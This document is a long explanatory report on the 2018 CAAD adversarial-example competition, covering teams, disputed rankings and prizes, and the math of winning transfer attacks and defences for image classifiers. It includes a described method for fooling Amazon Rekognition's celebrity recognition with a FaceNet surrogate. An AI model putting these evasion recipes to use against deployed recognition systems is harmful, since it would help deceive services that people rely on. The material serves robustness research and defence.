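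FAIR & JHU was a joint team from Facebook AI Research and Johns Hopkins University. Its members included Xie Cihang and Wu Yuxin, who also entered the live contest in Shanghai, and Kaiming He, known for the widely used ResNet image classifier. Xie and colleagues report that the team's defence withstood all 48 attackers on 50.6 per cent of the images, against 40.8 per cent for the runner-up. Every other defence scored below 10 per cent, and many below 1 per cent, so the ranking below second place rests on very few images.

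TSAIL was the only other team to place in the top three of all three tracks. GeekPwn names the team's members as Du Chao, Xiao Zihao, Pang Tianyu and Dong Yinpeng, all from Tsinghua.

GeekPwn describes the prize money confusingly. Its press release lists the prizes for each track and then adds that ysharma1126 "also took home $38,000 in special awards and mentioned prizes", as if this were a bonus. But the team had won two first prizes and one third prize, and

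16,000 + 16,000 + 6,000 = 38,000

The $100,000 budget was also too small to include a bonus, since each of the three tracks had $33,000 in prizes, for a total of $99,000. The $38,000 was almost certainly the team's ordinary winnings. On the same prize scale, TSAIL earned $24,000.

Dong, Zhang and Yu (2018), from the University of Science and Technology of China, say in *CAAD 2018: Powerful None-Access Black-Box Attack* that they came second in the non-targeted track under the team name Hooin Zira and third as DLight. But GeekPwn's ranking gives those places to Labmem2018 and TSAIL, and neither Hooin Zira nor DLight is in its top five for that track.

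The entrants were real. A team called dlight came fourth in defence, and the first author, Dong Xiaoyi, uses "dlight" in his university email address. GeekPwn says that dlight's members came from the AI company SenseTime and the Chinese University of Hong Kong. This is consistent with *Once a MAN* (Han, Dong and colleagues, 2019), which Dong wrote with researchers from a laboratory that the two institutions share.

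The places are harder to explain. Labmem2018 might be another name for Hooin Zira, which would account for second place. The sources would still disagree about third place, unless the organisers allowed each group only one position and moved TSAIL up. NorthwestSec's technical report doesn't resolve this, because the team's fourth place fits either version. Dong and colleagues may also have been quoting a provisional ranking. Without a published table of scores, GeekPwn's list is the better source, since the organisers ran the contest and paid the prizes.

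### Las Vegas

GeekPwn held the first live contest during DEF CON, a large annual hacker convention in Las Vegas. It named the event the CAAD CTF, after "capture the flag", a type of hacking contest in which teams often attack each other's systems while defending their own. KEEN (2018), the contest's organiser, called it the first capture-the-flag event in machine learning.

LG_Cat, a user of the Hak5 hacking forum, posted the format beforehand. Each team would bring an image classifier and play six rounds. In each round, the team would receive an image and have to alter it so that another team's classifier mistook it for an object the judges chose. Nobody would see the images until the contest began. The classifiers would also have to pass an accuracy test, because a classifier that gives the same answer to every image is very hard to mislead but useless.

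KEEN's report confirms that six teams took part and that the organisers drew the pairings at random on the spot. According to a machine-translated article on Alibaba Cloud's site, the attackers knew nothing about the structure of the opposing model and could not see its answers to other images. They therefore needed a targeted attack to transfer to a model they had never queried, which had been the weakest point of the 2017 contest. Even TSAIL's winning targeted attack that year had not transferred in the team's own tests, so TSAIL had focused on well-known models that the defenders were likely to use.

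TSAIL won in Las Vegas, where Pang Tianyu was among those representing it on stage. The team told Alibaba Cloud's reporter that it had built its altered images to fool several common classifiers at once, because such images are more likely to fool an unknown one. NorthwestSec came second and YYZZ third. The other three teams, UCNESL, Blade and JD-Omega, also received prizes.

With only six rounds, a good team could easily lose through an unlucky draw. If every team made one attack per round, the whole contest consisted of 36 attacks, compared with tens of millions of pairings at NIPS 2017. Bad luck may have affected Alzantot and Sharma, whose team later won the online contest in both kinds of attack. They gave a talk in the CAAD Village, the lecture programme that GeekPwn ran alongside the contest, and were probably the core of UCNESL, which finished outside the top three on stage. KEEN links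 UCNESL to Cornell University, where Sharma was then a visiting scientist, and NESL is the abbreviation of a laboratory at Alzantot's university.

### Schwarzenegger in Shanghai

The second CAAD CTF took place at the Himalaya Art Center in Shanghai on 24 October 2018. Six teams competed in two stages. IYSWIM won, OWLET came second and TSAIL third, and Blade, USTC-ALIBABA and RNG received special mentions. Jiang Changjian, who also presented the television show *The Brain*, hosted the event, and the organisers made his face one of the targets.

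According to Yicai Global, the teams had to make AI systems mistake a spacecraft for a stone, treat missiles as safe objects, and identify Jiang as Arnold Schwarzenegger. The last task required fooling the celebrity-recognition feature of Rekognition, Amazon's commercial image-analysis service. IYSWIM did this in 20 minutes and was the only team to complete all three tasks. The other five teams tried about 90 times without success.

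Wu Yuxin, one of the winners, told Yicai Global that he had found open-source code for FaceNet online and used it to train for the contest. FaceNet is a face-recognition model, designed by Google researchers, that turns a photograph into a list of numbers. Amazon did not publish the weights of its model, but FaceNet was free to download and could serve as a surrogate for it.

Neither Yicai Global nor GeekPwn describes the calculation. The usual way to use such a surrogate starts with a photograph x of the host and a photograph s of Schwarzenegger. If f is the surrogate, the attacker looks for a disturbance δ that makes the distance

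‖f(x + δ) − f(s)‖

as small as possible while no pixel value changes by more than ε. Each step computes the gradient of this distance and moves the pixels so as to reduce it. The result still looks like Jiang to a person, but to the surrogate it resembles Schwarzenegger. The attacker then submits the picture to Amazon and finds out whether Amazon's model relies on similar features of a face.

Reports differ on the size of the IYSWIM team. Yicai Global calls it a "group of six contestants", while GeekPwn says it had two members, Wu of Facebook AI Research and Xie of Johns Hopkins. GeekPwn is more likely to be right, and Yicai Global may have confused the number of team members with the number of teams in the final. Xie also had a history with the name, as an entry called "iyswim" came second in the defence track at NIPS 2017 and he co-authored the organisers' report on that contest.

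Yicai Global also writes that the team "broke into" Rekognition, which is misleading. IYSWIM used the service as any customer could and received a wrong answer. No data leaked, and Amazon's servers worked as intended.

Two people using free software made a large company's service give a specific wrong answer, which shows that keeping the model's weights secret was not enough to protect it. Five other capable teams failed, which suggests that the attack took skill and makes luck a less likely explanation.

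But the figures don't give an attack success rate, because neither report gives the number of images that IYSWIM submitted before one worked. One success in two attempts would mean something quite different from one in fifty. The teams presumably saw Amazon's answer after each attempt and could adjust the next picture, which would have made the task easier in one respect than the Las Vegas contest. *Adversarial Vision Challenge*, a report on a separate robustness competition, helps explain the difference by pointing out that attacks designed against a particular model test it harder than attacks designed without it in mind. Both reports also omit the size of the permitted changes and the confidence that Amazon attached to its answer. A picture covered in obvious noise, or a match that Amazon rated as doubtful, would be a weaker result.

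Yicai Global extended the lesson to shops and restaurants, citing the unstaffed shops opened by Tencent, Ant Financial and JD.com and a KFC in Hangzhou where customers paid with a smile. The contest offers little support for this. Celebrity recognition searches a catalogue of famous people for the best match to an uploaded picture. A payment system compares a customer in front of a camera with the owner of a particular account, and may check that the customer is a living person. To rob that account with IYSWIM's method, a thief would have to get the disturbance onto a real face and past the shop's camera.

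## How did the winning attacks work?

CAAD's contestants had to beat TSAIL's attack from NIPS 2017, which carries momentum from one step to the next. The overall winners, Sharma, Le and Alzantot, replaced this attack with a trained neural network in the non-targeted track. In the targeted track, they kept it but changed how it used the gradient.

### The momentum method

The fast gradient sign method computes the gradient once and takes one large step. An attacker can also take several small steps and recompute the gradient after each. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) compared the two methods in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, using 1,000 photographs, an ε of 16 and Google's Inception-v3 classifier as the surrogate. One step fooled Inception-v3 on 72.3 per cent of the images, and ten steps fooled it on all of them. But against Inception-v4, a related classifier that the attack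 had not used, one step succeeded on 28.2 per cent of the images and ten steps on only 22.8 per cent.

The extra steps fit the image too closely to the surrogate. Classifiers trained on the same task have similar boundaries between labels, but each also has small irregular regions where it alone gives a wrong answer. An attack that follows one model's gradient step by step can easily end up in such a region, and the resulting image then doesn't fool other models.

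TSAIL's remedy was to base each step on all the gradients so far:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇J(xₜ) / ‖∇J(xₜ)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

Here xₜ is the image after t steps and g is the running total, which starts at zero. Gradients vary a lot in size from step to step, so the attack divides each new one by ‖∇J‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of its entries, to give them all the same weight. The decay factor μ sets how much of the old total is kept. If μ is 0, the method is the ordinary step-by-step attack. TSAIL used 1, which worked best in its tests and makes g the plain sum of all the gradients so far. The step size α is ε divided by the number of steps, so no pixel value can move by more than ε in total. A program that takes larger steps has to clip each value to keep it within ε of its original.

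For example, if ε is 16 and the attack takes four steps, each step changes a pixel value by α = 4. If the gradients for one pixel value are +3, +2, −1 and +2 in arbitrary units, then without momentum the value moves up, up, down and up, and ends 8 above where it started. With μ = 1, the running totals are 3, 5, 4 and 6, all positive, so the value moves up every time and ends 16 above. The single negative gradient no longer reverses a step, which makes the attack less likely to settle in a region specific to the surrogate.

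The example also suggests that some of the gain may come simply from a larger disturbance, a possibility Dong, Liao and colleagues mention themselves. The budget limits how far each value may move but sets no separate limit on the total change, and an attack that keeps moving in one direction uses more of what it is allowed. The momentum attack fooled Inception-v4 48.8 per cent of the time, more than double the rate of the ordinary ten-step attack. As the number of steps grew from one to ten, the ordinary attack gradually became worse at fooling other models, while the momentum attack stayed about as effective.

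TSAIL's other measure was to attack an ensemble, meaning several surrogates at once. A classifier produces a raw score for each label, called a logit, before it converts the scores into probabilities. TSAIL averaged the logits of K models,

l(x) = Σ wₖ · lₖ(x)

with weights w that add up to 1, and attacked the average as if it were one model. A quirk of one surrogate is then of little use to the attack, because the others don't share it. With three surrogates, the momentum attack fooled Inception-v3, which wasn't among them, on 87.9 per cent of images. Each of the three used alone had managed between 53.6 and 69.8 per cent. Averaging the logits also worked better than averaging the final probabilities, which gave 83.3 per cent.

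Dong, Liao and colleagues compare making an adversarial example on surrogate models to training a classifier. The surrogates correspond to the training data and the unknown target to the test data. The usual ways of helping a classifier generalise, such as more data and a steadier optimiser, also help an adversarial example transfer. The method still had trouble with adversarially trained models, which are trained on altered images as well as ordinary ones. It succeeded on only 23.3 per cent of images against the most resistant of these, a version of Inception-ResNet-v2, even with six other models as surrogates.

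Using many surrogates takes time. TSAIL's ten steps on eight surrogates required 80 gradient calculations per photograph, and Kurakin and colleagues report that the program took a median of 423 seconds for 100 images. CAAD allowed only one second per image, so Sharma and colleagues cut the steps from ten to seven. They kept all eight surrogates because they judged that variety mattered more than the number of steps for a non-targeted attack.

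### A network trained in advance

Their winning non-targeted attack avoided this problem by doing nearly all the work before the contest started its clock. An adversarial transformation network is a neural network that takes in a photograph and puts out a disturbance for it. The attacker trains it against a set of surrogates, whose weights stay fixed, by adjusting its own weights θ to make

Σ J(f(x + a(x; θ)), y)

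as large as possible. The sum runs over the training photographs x with their correct labels y, f is a surrogate, and a(x; θ) is the disturbance, which the network keeps within the budget. Training can take days. Afterwards the network handles a new photograph in a single pass.

The team probably didn't train the network itself. It reported that it lacked the resources to train one for targeted attacks and couldn't find one ready-made, which suggests that it had found one for non-targeted attacks. One candidate is the network that Takuya Akiba, Seiya Tokui and Motoki Abe of the Japanese company Preferred Networks built for NIPS 2017. They trained it against eight classifiers, for every whole-number budget from 4 to 16, and came fourth as team iwiwi.

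CAAD's budget was 32, twice the largest that the network knew. Sharma and colleagues therefore had it produce a disturbance δ for a budget of 16 and doubled it:

x′ = x + 2δ

This crude step suits a non-targeted attack, where any wrong label will do.

The team compared this attack with the seven-step momentum attack on the 1,000 practice images. The targets included two of the team's own defences and the two best defences of 2017, which were TSAIL's guided denoiser and a defence that randomly resizes each picture.

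| Target | Errors on unaltered images | Momentum, 7 steps | Trained network, doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 3.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Adversarially trained Inception-ResNet-v2 | 3.5% | 98.5% | 99.9% |
| NASNet | 1.9% | 92.9% | 100% |
| Guided denoiser | 1.7% | 69.9% | 100% |
| Randomised defence | 2.9% | 71.5% | 99.9% |
| Two-bit defence | 10.7% | 60.4% | 98.0% |
| Dropout defence | 22.2% | 60.8% | 66.7% |

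These are the winners' own development figures, and no official scores are available to check them against. The first column shows that the dropout defence, which deletes pixels at random and fills in the gaps, misread 22.2 per cent of the unaltered photographs, so the defence itself accounts for a good part of the 66.7 per cent. Only NASNet, a strong classifier designed by computer search, was entirely new to both attacks, because the two 2017 defences put a protective step in front of models that included some of the surrogates.

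According to Kurakin and colleagues, iwiwi's network erases fine texture from an image and adds a jigsaw-like pattern, and classifiers then label the image "jigsaw puzzle", one of ImageNet's labels. Any classifier trained on ImageNet has learned to recognize jigsaws, which probably helps explain why the attack transfers so well. The attack resembles drawing a second object over the first more than adding hidden noise. Its drawback is that a defender who knows about the pattern can stop the classifier from giving that label.

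Sharma and colleagues write that such a network is faster than even the one-step gradient method. This doesn't seem to hold for iwiwi's network, which also takes a gradient from one of the surrogates as a hint. At NIPS 2017 it needed a median of 76 seconds for 100 images, compared with 17 for the organisers' one-step program. That would still have met CAAD's time limit even on the old processor, unlike TSAIL's 423 seconds.

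### The Chinese university variant

Dong, Zhang and Yu, from the University of Science and Technology of China, also entered trained networks in the non-targeted track. They changed both the networks' training loss and how the networks connected to the surrogate.

Their loss uses only the surrogate's highest and second-highest label probabilities for the altered image, P₁ and P₂. While the top label is still the one the surrogate gave the original photograph, the loss is P₁ − P₂, so training shrinks that label's lead. Once a wrong label is on top, the loss becomes P₂ − P₁, so training widens the wrong label's lead. For example, the loss is 0.3 if the original label leads by 0.6 to 0.3, and −0.5 if a wrong label leads by 0.7 to 0.2. Training therefore continues to strengthen the attack after the surrogate has been fooled, and images that fool the surrogate by a wide margin are more likely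 to fool another model.

With several surrogates, this could lead the network to learn to fool only the easiest one. The team therefore stopped the loss on each surrogate from falling below −0.9. Once a wrong label leads by 0.9 on one surrogate, a larger lead there no longer reduces the loss, so training concentrates on the others.

The other change was a noise module, which added random noise to each altered image during training before the image was passed to the surrogate. This kept the network from relying on patterns that a little noise would destroy. With Inception-v3 as the only surrogate and ε at 16, the module raised the share of images that fooled one adversarially trained model from 58 to 83 per cent, and the share that fooled another from 47 to 80 per cent. The team also tried passing the images through small filter networks instead of adding noise, but this helped little and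 sometimes made the results worse.

The finished network changed the labels of 90% of images, averaged over seven models it had not trained against, compared with 31% for a ten-step momentum attack using the same surrogate. The team trained a second network to change the surrogate's internal description of the image instead of its answer, and that network changed the labels of 55% of images.

Much of this advantage disappeared when the team resized the images, enlarging each one from 299 pixels across to 399, shrinking it to 199 and restoring it to 299. On Inception-ResNet-v2, the trained network's fooling rate fell from 0.93 to 0.34, while the momentum method's fell from 0.38 to 0.25. On ResNet-101, the network's rate after resizing was higher, at 0.72. An image 199 pixels across has 44 per cent as many pixels as one of 299, so the resizing discards fine detail, and the network's disturbances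 evidently depended on that detail. Training with noise had made them resistant to noise but not to resizing.

### Smoothing the gradient and resizing the image

The momentum method was weak at targeted attacks. Sharma and colleagues ignored the time limit and ran TSAIL's targeted attack for 1,000 steps. It produced the chosen label on every image for Inception-v3, one of the surrogate models used to craft the attack, but on only 0.52 per cent of images for NASNet, which was not a surrogate. The extra computation made the attack better at fooling its surrogates but did not help it fool other models.

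They first tried changing the image at random before each gradient calculation. The program enlarges the image slightly, by a random amount, and places it at a random position on a blank background of fixed size. The attack therefore has to find a disturbance that still works after small shifts. The idea came from Xie Cihang and others, who had used the same operation as a defence at NIPS 2017.

With 100 steps this brought success on NASNet to 42.5 per cent, and with 1,000 steps to 71.5 per cent. But the contest left time for only ten steps, which gave 0.86 per cent. Success against the surrogates also dropped sharply, to 17.9 per cent on the adversarially trained Inception-ResNet-v2. Each gradient is computed on a differently placed picture, so successive steps partly cancel one another and the attack needs many of them to settle. Sangxia Huang, who came second in both attack tracks in 2017,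 had the same problem. According to Kurakin and colleagues, Huang used random transformations in the non-targeted attack but left them out of the targeted one because they severely reduced success even on known models.

Smoothing the gradient solved the problem of time. Before taking the sign, the program replaces each entry of the gradient with a weighted average of the entries around it, using a Gaussian curve to give nearer entries more weight. If five neighbouring entries in a row are +3, +2, −1, +3 and +2, the plain sign method raises four of the pixel values and lowers the middle one. If the program first averages each entry equally with its two neighbours, the middle entry becomes (2 − 1 + 3)/3, or about +1.3, and all five pixel values go up together. The resulting disturbance looks like soft blotches instead of the fine grain that the plain method produces.

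The table gives the share of practice images on which each version produced the chosen label after ten steps.

| Method | Inception-v3 (surrogate) | Adversarially trained Inception-ResNet-v2 (surrogate) | NASNet (unseen) | Guided denoiser | Randomised defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 99.7% | 87.4% | 0.12% | 0% | 0.05% |
| With random resizing | 73.5% | 17.9% | 0.86% | 0.05% | 17.6% |
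| With smoothing | 99.8% | 82.4% | 29.6% | 62.9% | 45.3% |
| With both | 98.1% | 72.7% | 45.9% | 62.0% | 58.4% |

Together, the two changes raised the attack's success rate on NASNet from about one image in a thousand to nearly half. Its success rate on the adversarially trained surrogate fell from 87.4 to 72.7 per cent, a small drop compared with the one caused by resizing alone. Neither change helped against the team's own dropout defence, where the combined attack succeeded on 0.1 per cent of images.

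These figures also come from development, not from the exact program that won. For the final entry, the team replaced Inception-v3 with a fifth adversarially trained surrogate, because they expected few defenders to rely on an ordinary model, and resized the image at only half the steps. The paper gives no success rates for that version.

### Why smoothing works

Sharma, Le and Alzantot admitted that they did not understand why smoothing was so effective. Two papers offered explanations the next year.

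One came from TSAIL's members at Tsinghua. Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, start with an attacker who wants a disturbance that still works if the picture moves a little. The attacker could try to increase the loss on many shifted copies at once:

Σ wᵢⱼ · J(Tᵢⱼ(x), y)

Here Tᵢⱼ shifts the image by i pixels along one axis and j along the other, and the weights w are smaller for larger shifts. With shifts of up to 7 pixels in each direction, there are 15 × 15 = 225 copies of the image, so each step would need 225 gradients.

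There is a shortcut, because image classifiers respond in nearly the same way to a picture and to the same picture moved by a few pixels. The gradient for a shifted copy is therefore nearly the same as the gradient for the original. The attacker has to move it back by the same distance to line it up with the unshifted image, and adding up all the copies then means adding up one gradient in 225 slightly different positions. That sum is the same as a smoothed gradient:

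Σ wᵢⱼ · T₋ᵢ₋ⱼ(∇J(x)) = W ∗ ∇J(x)

where W is the grid of weights and ∗ means smoothing with it. So one gradient does the work of 225.

On this account, smoothing and random resizing are both ways to find a disturbance that works on many versions of a picture, but resizing tries one version per step while smoothing covers a whole range of shifts. That would explain why smoothing worked in ten steps and resizing needed a hundred. In non-targeted attacks, the best version of the Tsinghua team's attack got past eight defences on 82 per cent of images on average.

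The other paper came from the CAAD winner. In *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019) describe a disturbance by its frequencies, where low frequencies are broad patches and high frequencies are fine grain. Smoothing removes the high frequencies. This might have helped only because it leaves the attack fewer possibilities to search. To test that, they restricted the momentum attack in turn to low, middle, high and randomly chosen frequencies. One version kept only 18.3 per cent of the components. Low frequencies did best throughout, so it matters which components the attack keeps.

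They also found that low-frequency attacks transferred much better than ordinary ones against adversarially trained models, but no better between two undefended models. The best defences of 2017 turned out to be roughly as vulnerable to broad patches as undefended models, because their makers had trained and tested them against the fine-grained noise that existing attacks produced.

The winners' success on NASNet, an undefended model, is a different case from this finding, though the two seem to conflict. Four of the five surrogates in that test were adversarially trained, so the transfer was mostly from defended models to an undefended one.

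### How much the rules helped

The trained network suited CAAD's rules partly because they allowed only one second per photograph. A real attacker could also train a network beforehand but would seldom face that time limit, so the contest made step-by-step attacks look worse than they would be in practice.

But the time limit can't explain the whole gap. TSAIL's own tests suggest that losing three steps made little difference to how well momentum transfers. Dong, Zhang and Yu gave momentum its full ten steps and still measured 0.31 against 0.90, although they were testing their own invention. A trained network must use the same weights for every photograph, so it can't exploit quirks of a single image, which is probably a real advantage.

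The budget mattered more. In the same team's tests, the trained network did poorly when ε was 6 or less. It beat the momentum method on an unseen model only when ε was above 8, and at 32 it fooled that model almost every time. CAAD's budget was therefore close to ideal for it. At NIPS 2017, where half of the possible budgets were 8 or less, iwiwi's network came fourth. Doubling a disturbance also makes it easier to see, so it is an option only for an attacker who doesn't mind being noticed.

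In the targeted track, the attackers benefited from knowing what the defenders were likely to use. Adversarial training on ImageNet takes so much computation that contestants relied on a handful of published models. The randomised defence was built around one of these, the adversarially trained Inception-ResNet-v2, and the guided denoiser used it as one of its four models. The attackers also had it among their surrogates. Their success rates of 62.0 and 58.4 per cent on these two defences mainly show that attackers can still exploit their knowledge of a model when a protective step is placed in front of it.

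Sharma, Ding and Brubaker later kept that model out of the surrogates and ran targeted low-frequency attacks on defences built around it, with the same budget of 32 and ten steps. The attacks did not transfer. The test omitted the random resizing, so it isn't an exact repeat, but the result suggests that the contest entry would have done much worse against a defender who had trained a model privately.

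The result on NASNet is better evidence of a general weakness, because nobody had used that model to build the attack, and the program still made it give one chosen label out of 1,000 on 45.9 per cent of the images. Some of the same changes to an image must therefore push models with different designs towards a particular label, at least when the changes are broad and strong.

### Transfer attacks in 2025 and 2026

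Researchers have since developed these methods much further. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, tested more than 100 transfer attacks under the same conditions. For most of the non-targeted attacks, they used ResNet-50 as the only surrogate, a perturbation budget of 16 and ten steps. They ran each attack against eight ordinary classifiers, including the surrogate, and five defences.

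| Non-targeted attack | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| One-step gradient sign | 30.3% |
| Ten steps without momentum | 27.7% |
| Momentum | 38.3% |
| Momentum with smoothing | 38.8% |
| Momentum with random resizing | 49.6% |
| Best trained network | 75.1% |
| Best method overall | 91.2% |

On average, smoothing adds almost nothing, because it helps against some targets and hurts against others. Against DiffPure, a defence that uses an image generator to clean up the picture, smoothing raised the momentum attack's success rate from 13.3 to 32.3 per cent. Against Swin, an undefended classifier of a newer design, it lowered the rate from 28.1 to 19.0 per cent. This agrees with the 2019 finding that low frequencies help mainly against defences.

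The best method, OPS, extends the idea behind random resizing by applying many random transformations and small disturbances while it computes the gradient. It fooled every undefended model on at least 90 per cent of images. Wang and colleagues warn that many recent attacks owe their gains to computing gradients for many copies of each picture, and this extra computation is what ruled out longer runs at CAAD. They also found that several newer gradient methods, which their inventors had compared with weak alternatives, did worse than an existing one.

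Adversarial training has resisted attacks better than these averages suggest. Almost every non-targeted attack in the benchmark scored between 38 and 51 per cent on the adversarially trained model, and even the one-step method from 2014 scored 40. The benchmark counts every wrong answer as a success, and when weak and strong attacks score nearly the same, many of the errors probably have little to do with the attack.

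Targeted attacks remain much weaker there. With 300 steps, the best one produced the chosen label on 56.6 per cent of images on average, but on only 0.2 per cent for the adversarially trained model. Nearly all the others were just as ineffective against that model. OPS was an exception at 45.2 per cent, which is oddly higher than the 19.7 per cent it reached on VGG-16, an old classifier with no defence.

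Such benchmarks may still understate attackers' strength. Their surrogates are usually undefended, whereas Sharma's team used adversarially trained ones for its targeted attack in 2018. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) measures the difference by treating the attacker's choices as moves in a game. On ImageNet, an attacker who can also choose a defended surrogate reduces the target's accuracy 2.15 times as much as one who can't, though the absolute difference is only 4.22 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, which has much smaller images, the ratio is 3.73 and the difference is 12.58 points.

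The momentum update is still in use. Wang and colleagues build most of their attacks on it. Like TSAIL, *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) attributes the update's success to momentum keeping the direction of the steps stable.

People can often see the changes to the images, however. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker had already found that low-frequency disturbances are visible at a budget of 16, half of what CAAD allowed. *SCOOTER* (2025) tested several attacks on human viewers, including one derived from the winning entry in a 2021 contest that set no fixed limit on pixel changes. That attack transfers from several surrogate models and searches for the smallest budget that works for each image, but its images still failed a statistical test of whether people find them indistinguishable from real photographs.

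## How did the defences work, and how well did they hold?

Teams that entered CAAD's defence track in 2018 could borrow three methods from NIPS 2017. They could train a classifier on attacked images, clean each image before classifying it, or resize each image at random. By the time registration opened in May 2018, researchers had shown that cleaning and resizing fail completely against an attacker who knows about them. The winning team relied mainly on training its classifier on attacked images.

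### Adversarial training

Ordinary training adjusts a classifier's weights θ to reduce its average loss on a set of photographs. Adversarial training first alters each photograph to make the loss as large as possible, and then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered version:

min_θ Σ max_{|δ| ≤ ε} J(x + δ, y; θ)

Here δ is the disturbance, y is the correct label and the sum runs over the training photographs. The inner maximum is the attacker's task and the outer minimum is the defender's.

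In the toy panda model, the attack changed a panda's score from +0.5 to −0.5. Adversarial training counts that panda as a mistake, although ordinary training counts it as correct. Making all the weights larger doesn't help, since the attack's effect on the score grows with them. The model has to rely on inputs that differ between pandas and gibbons by more than the attacker can change.

For a deep network nobody has a formula for the inner maximum, so the defender runs an attack on every batch of training images. A one-step attack is cheap but can teach the network the wrong thing. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measured how far the loss around an image departs from the straight line that its gradient predicts:

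γ = max_{|δ| ≤ ε} |J(x + δ) − J(x) − δ · ∇J(x)|

γ was around 10 in networks trained against one or two attack steps, and around 0.1 in those trained against four or more. A large γ means the loss is so jagged near the image that the gradient no longer leads to the adversarial examples, although they still exist. The defence then looks strong because a weak attack fails, but a better attack succeeds.

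The NIPS organisers included a published adversarially trained model, Inception-ResNet-v2, as a baseline. It classified 77.3 per cent of the attacked images correctly on average, which would have ranked it 56th. Kurakin and colleagues report that its accuracy was 1.9 per cent against the attacker most effective against it.

### Cleaning the image

TSAIL's winning defence in 2017 put another neural network in front of the unmodified classifiers to remove the disturbance. In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017), Liao, Liang and colleagues first trained such a network to make each attacked photograph match the original pixel by pixel. With ε at 16, this reduced the average difference from the original by more than 60 per cent. But adding the denoiser lowered accuracy from 14.4 to 13.8 per cent, because the classifier's layers amplified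 the small errors that remained.

The team therefore changed what the denoiser had to match. If x is the original photograph, x̂ is the cleaned one and f_l is the output of one of the classifier's last layers, the new loss was

L = ‖f_l(x̂) − f_l(x)‖

The denoiser now had to restore the classifier's internal description of the picture. Accuracy rose to 69.2 per cent on the same attacked images and fell by only half a point, to 76.2 per cent, on unaltered ones. Pixel by pixel, the cleaned images still differed more from the originals than the attacked images did. The denoiser was partly adding its own disturbance, which pushed the classifier back towards the right answer.

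Liao and colleagues called some of their tests white-box, but they acknowledge in a footnote that these attacks were aimed at the classifier and ignored the denoiser. A denoiser is an ordinary neural network, so an attacker who has its weights can compute the gradient through the denoiser and the classifier together. Athalye and Carlini (2018) did this in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, using a standard attack and an ε of only 4. Accuracy fell to 0 per cent, and a targeted version of the attack produced the chosen label every time.

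### Resizing at random

The runner-up at NIPS 2017 randomly altered each image before classifying it. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017) describe the method in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*. They used the same Inception-ResNet-v2 model as the organisers' baseline. Their program enlarged each image from 299 pixels across to a random size between 310 and 330, placed it at a random position on a blank square 331 pixels across, and flipped it half the time. It repeated this 30 times and averaged the predictions. The method needed no new training and raised the baseline's score from 77.3 to 92.4 per cent.

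An attacker tunes a disturbance to exact pixel positions, and the defence was meant to make it impossible to know where those pixels would end up. These settings give 3,794 combinations of size and position, or 7,588 with the flips. The team thought it was computationally impossible to attack so many possibilities at once.

But an attacker doesn't have to try them all. If t is a random resizing, the gradient of the average loss equals the average of the gradients:

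∇E[J(f(t(x)), y)] = E[∇J(f(t(x)), y)]

A handful of random resizings at each step gives a usable estimate of the right-hand side, and the errors average out over many steps. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used this method to attack the defence with an ε of 8 in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). Accuracy fell to 0.0 per cent, compared with 32.8 per cent under the defenders' own strongest attack, even though an image counted as broken only if it was misclassified in all ten trials. They tested the resizing with an ordinary Inception-v3, and the contest entry might have held up better because it used an adversarially trained model.

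Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from one 2018 conference and found that seven worked by making the gradient useless to the attacker. They defeated six of these completely and one partly. The other two used adversarial training, and the attacks did not reduce either below its originally reported accuracy.

### Did secrecy protect the defences?

CAAD and its predecessor hid the defences from the attackers, so these white-box results may not apply to those contests. Liao and colleagues argued that black-box defences are more useful because attackers seldom have a model's weights in practice. Athalye and Carlini replied that any serious attacker would at least suspect a defence and try to get around it. In their experience, defences that fail in the white-box setting tend to fail in the black-box setting too.

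A test by Xie and colleagues, who won CAAD's defence track, supports that reply. Under CAAD's rules, they ran the five best attacks of NIPS 2017, all written before anyone outside TSAIL had seen the guided denoiser, against it. The denoiser classified all five attacked versions correctly for only 0.04 per cent of the images, or about 20 out of 50,000. Without the two most effective attacks, iwiwi's trained network and toshi_k's entry, the figure was 13.4 per cent. The test was harsh because its budget of 32 was twice what TSAIL had trained for, but Xie and colleagues had also trained their own models at 16.

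### The winning defence

The winners used adversarial training on a scale that few contestants had the computing power to match. Before each weight update, they ran a 30-step attack on the current batch, usually from a random starting point within the allowed perturbation. Each attack targeted a randomly chosen wrong label, and the network trained only on the attacked images. With 30 attack steps per update, training took roughly 30 times as much computation as usual. Training a ResNet-152 took 52 hours on 128 graphics processors, which would be about nine months on one.

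Their other idea came from studying the feature maps that a classifier's middle layers produce. These are grids of numbers that record where in the picture the network has found a certain pattern. For a clean photograph of a clock, the high values in a map might lie mostly along the clock's edges. After an attack that a person would barely notice, the same map had high values all over the picture, including the empty background.

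The team added blocks that smooth these maps. At each position i, the block replaces the features xᵢ with a weighted average over all positions j:

yᵢ = (1/C) · Σⱼ w(xᵢ, xⱼ) · xⱼ

The weight w is larger for positions with similar features, and C scales the result. Suppose four patches of plain sky should each produce a response of 1, but an attack raises one to 5. With equal weights, the average is 2, so most of the false response disappears.

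Smoothing also removes genuine detail, so the block passes the smoothed features through a small trainable layer and adds the output to the original features. Removing the trainable layer reduced accuracy under a 100-step white-box attack from 45.5 to 36.8 per cent. The network failed to train without the step that adds the original features back.

Xie and colleagues measured what each ingredient contributed by running the five attacks from NIPS 2017 under CAAD's budget and its all-or-nothing rule.

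| Defence | Images read correctly in all five versions |
|---|---|
| TSAIL's guided denoiser | 0.04% |
| ResNet-152 with adversarial training only | 43.1% |
| Four added blocks with the smoothing removed | 44.1% |
| Four smoothing blocks | 46.4% |
| A smoothing block after every stage of the network | 49.5% |

Adversarial training accounts for most of the result, and the smoothing adds a few points. The smoothing has to cover the whole picture, because blocks that averaged only neighbouring positions did about as well as blocks with no smoothing.

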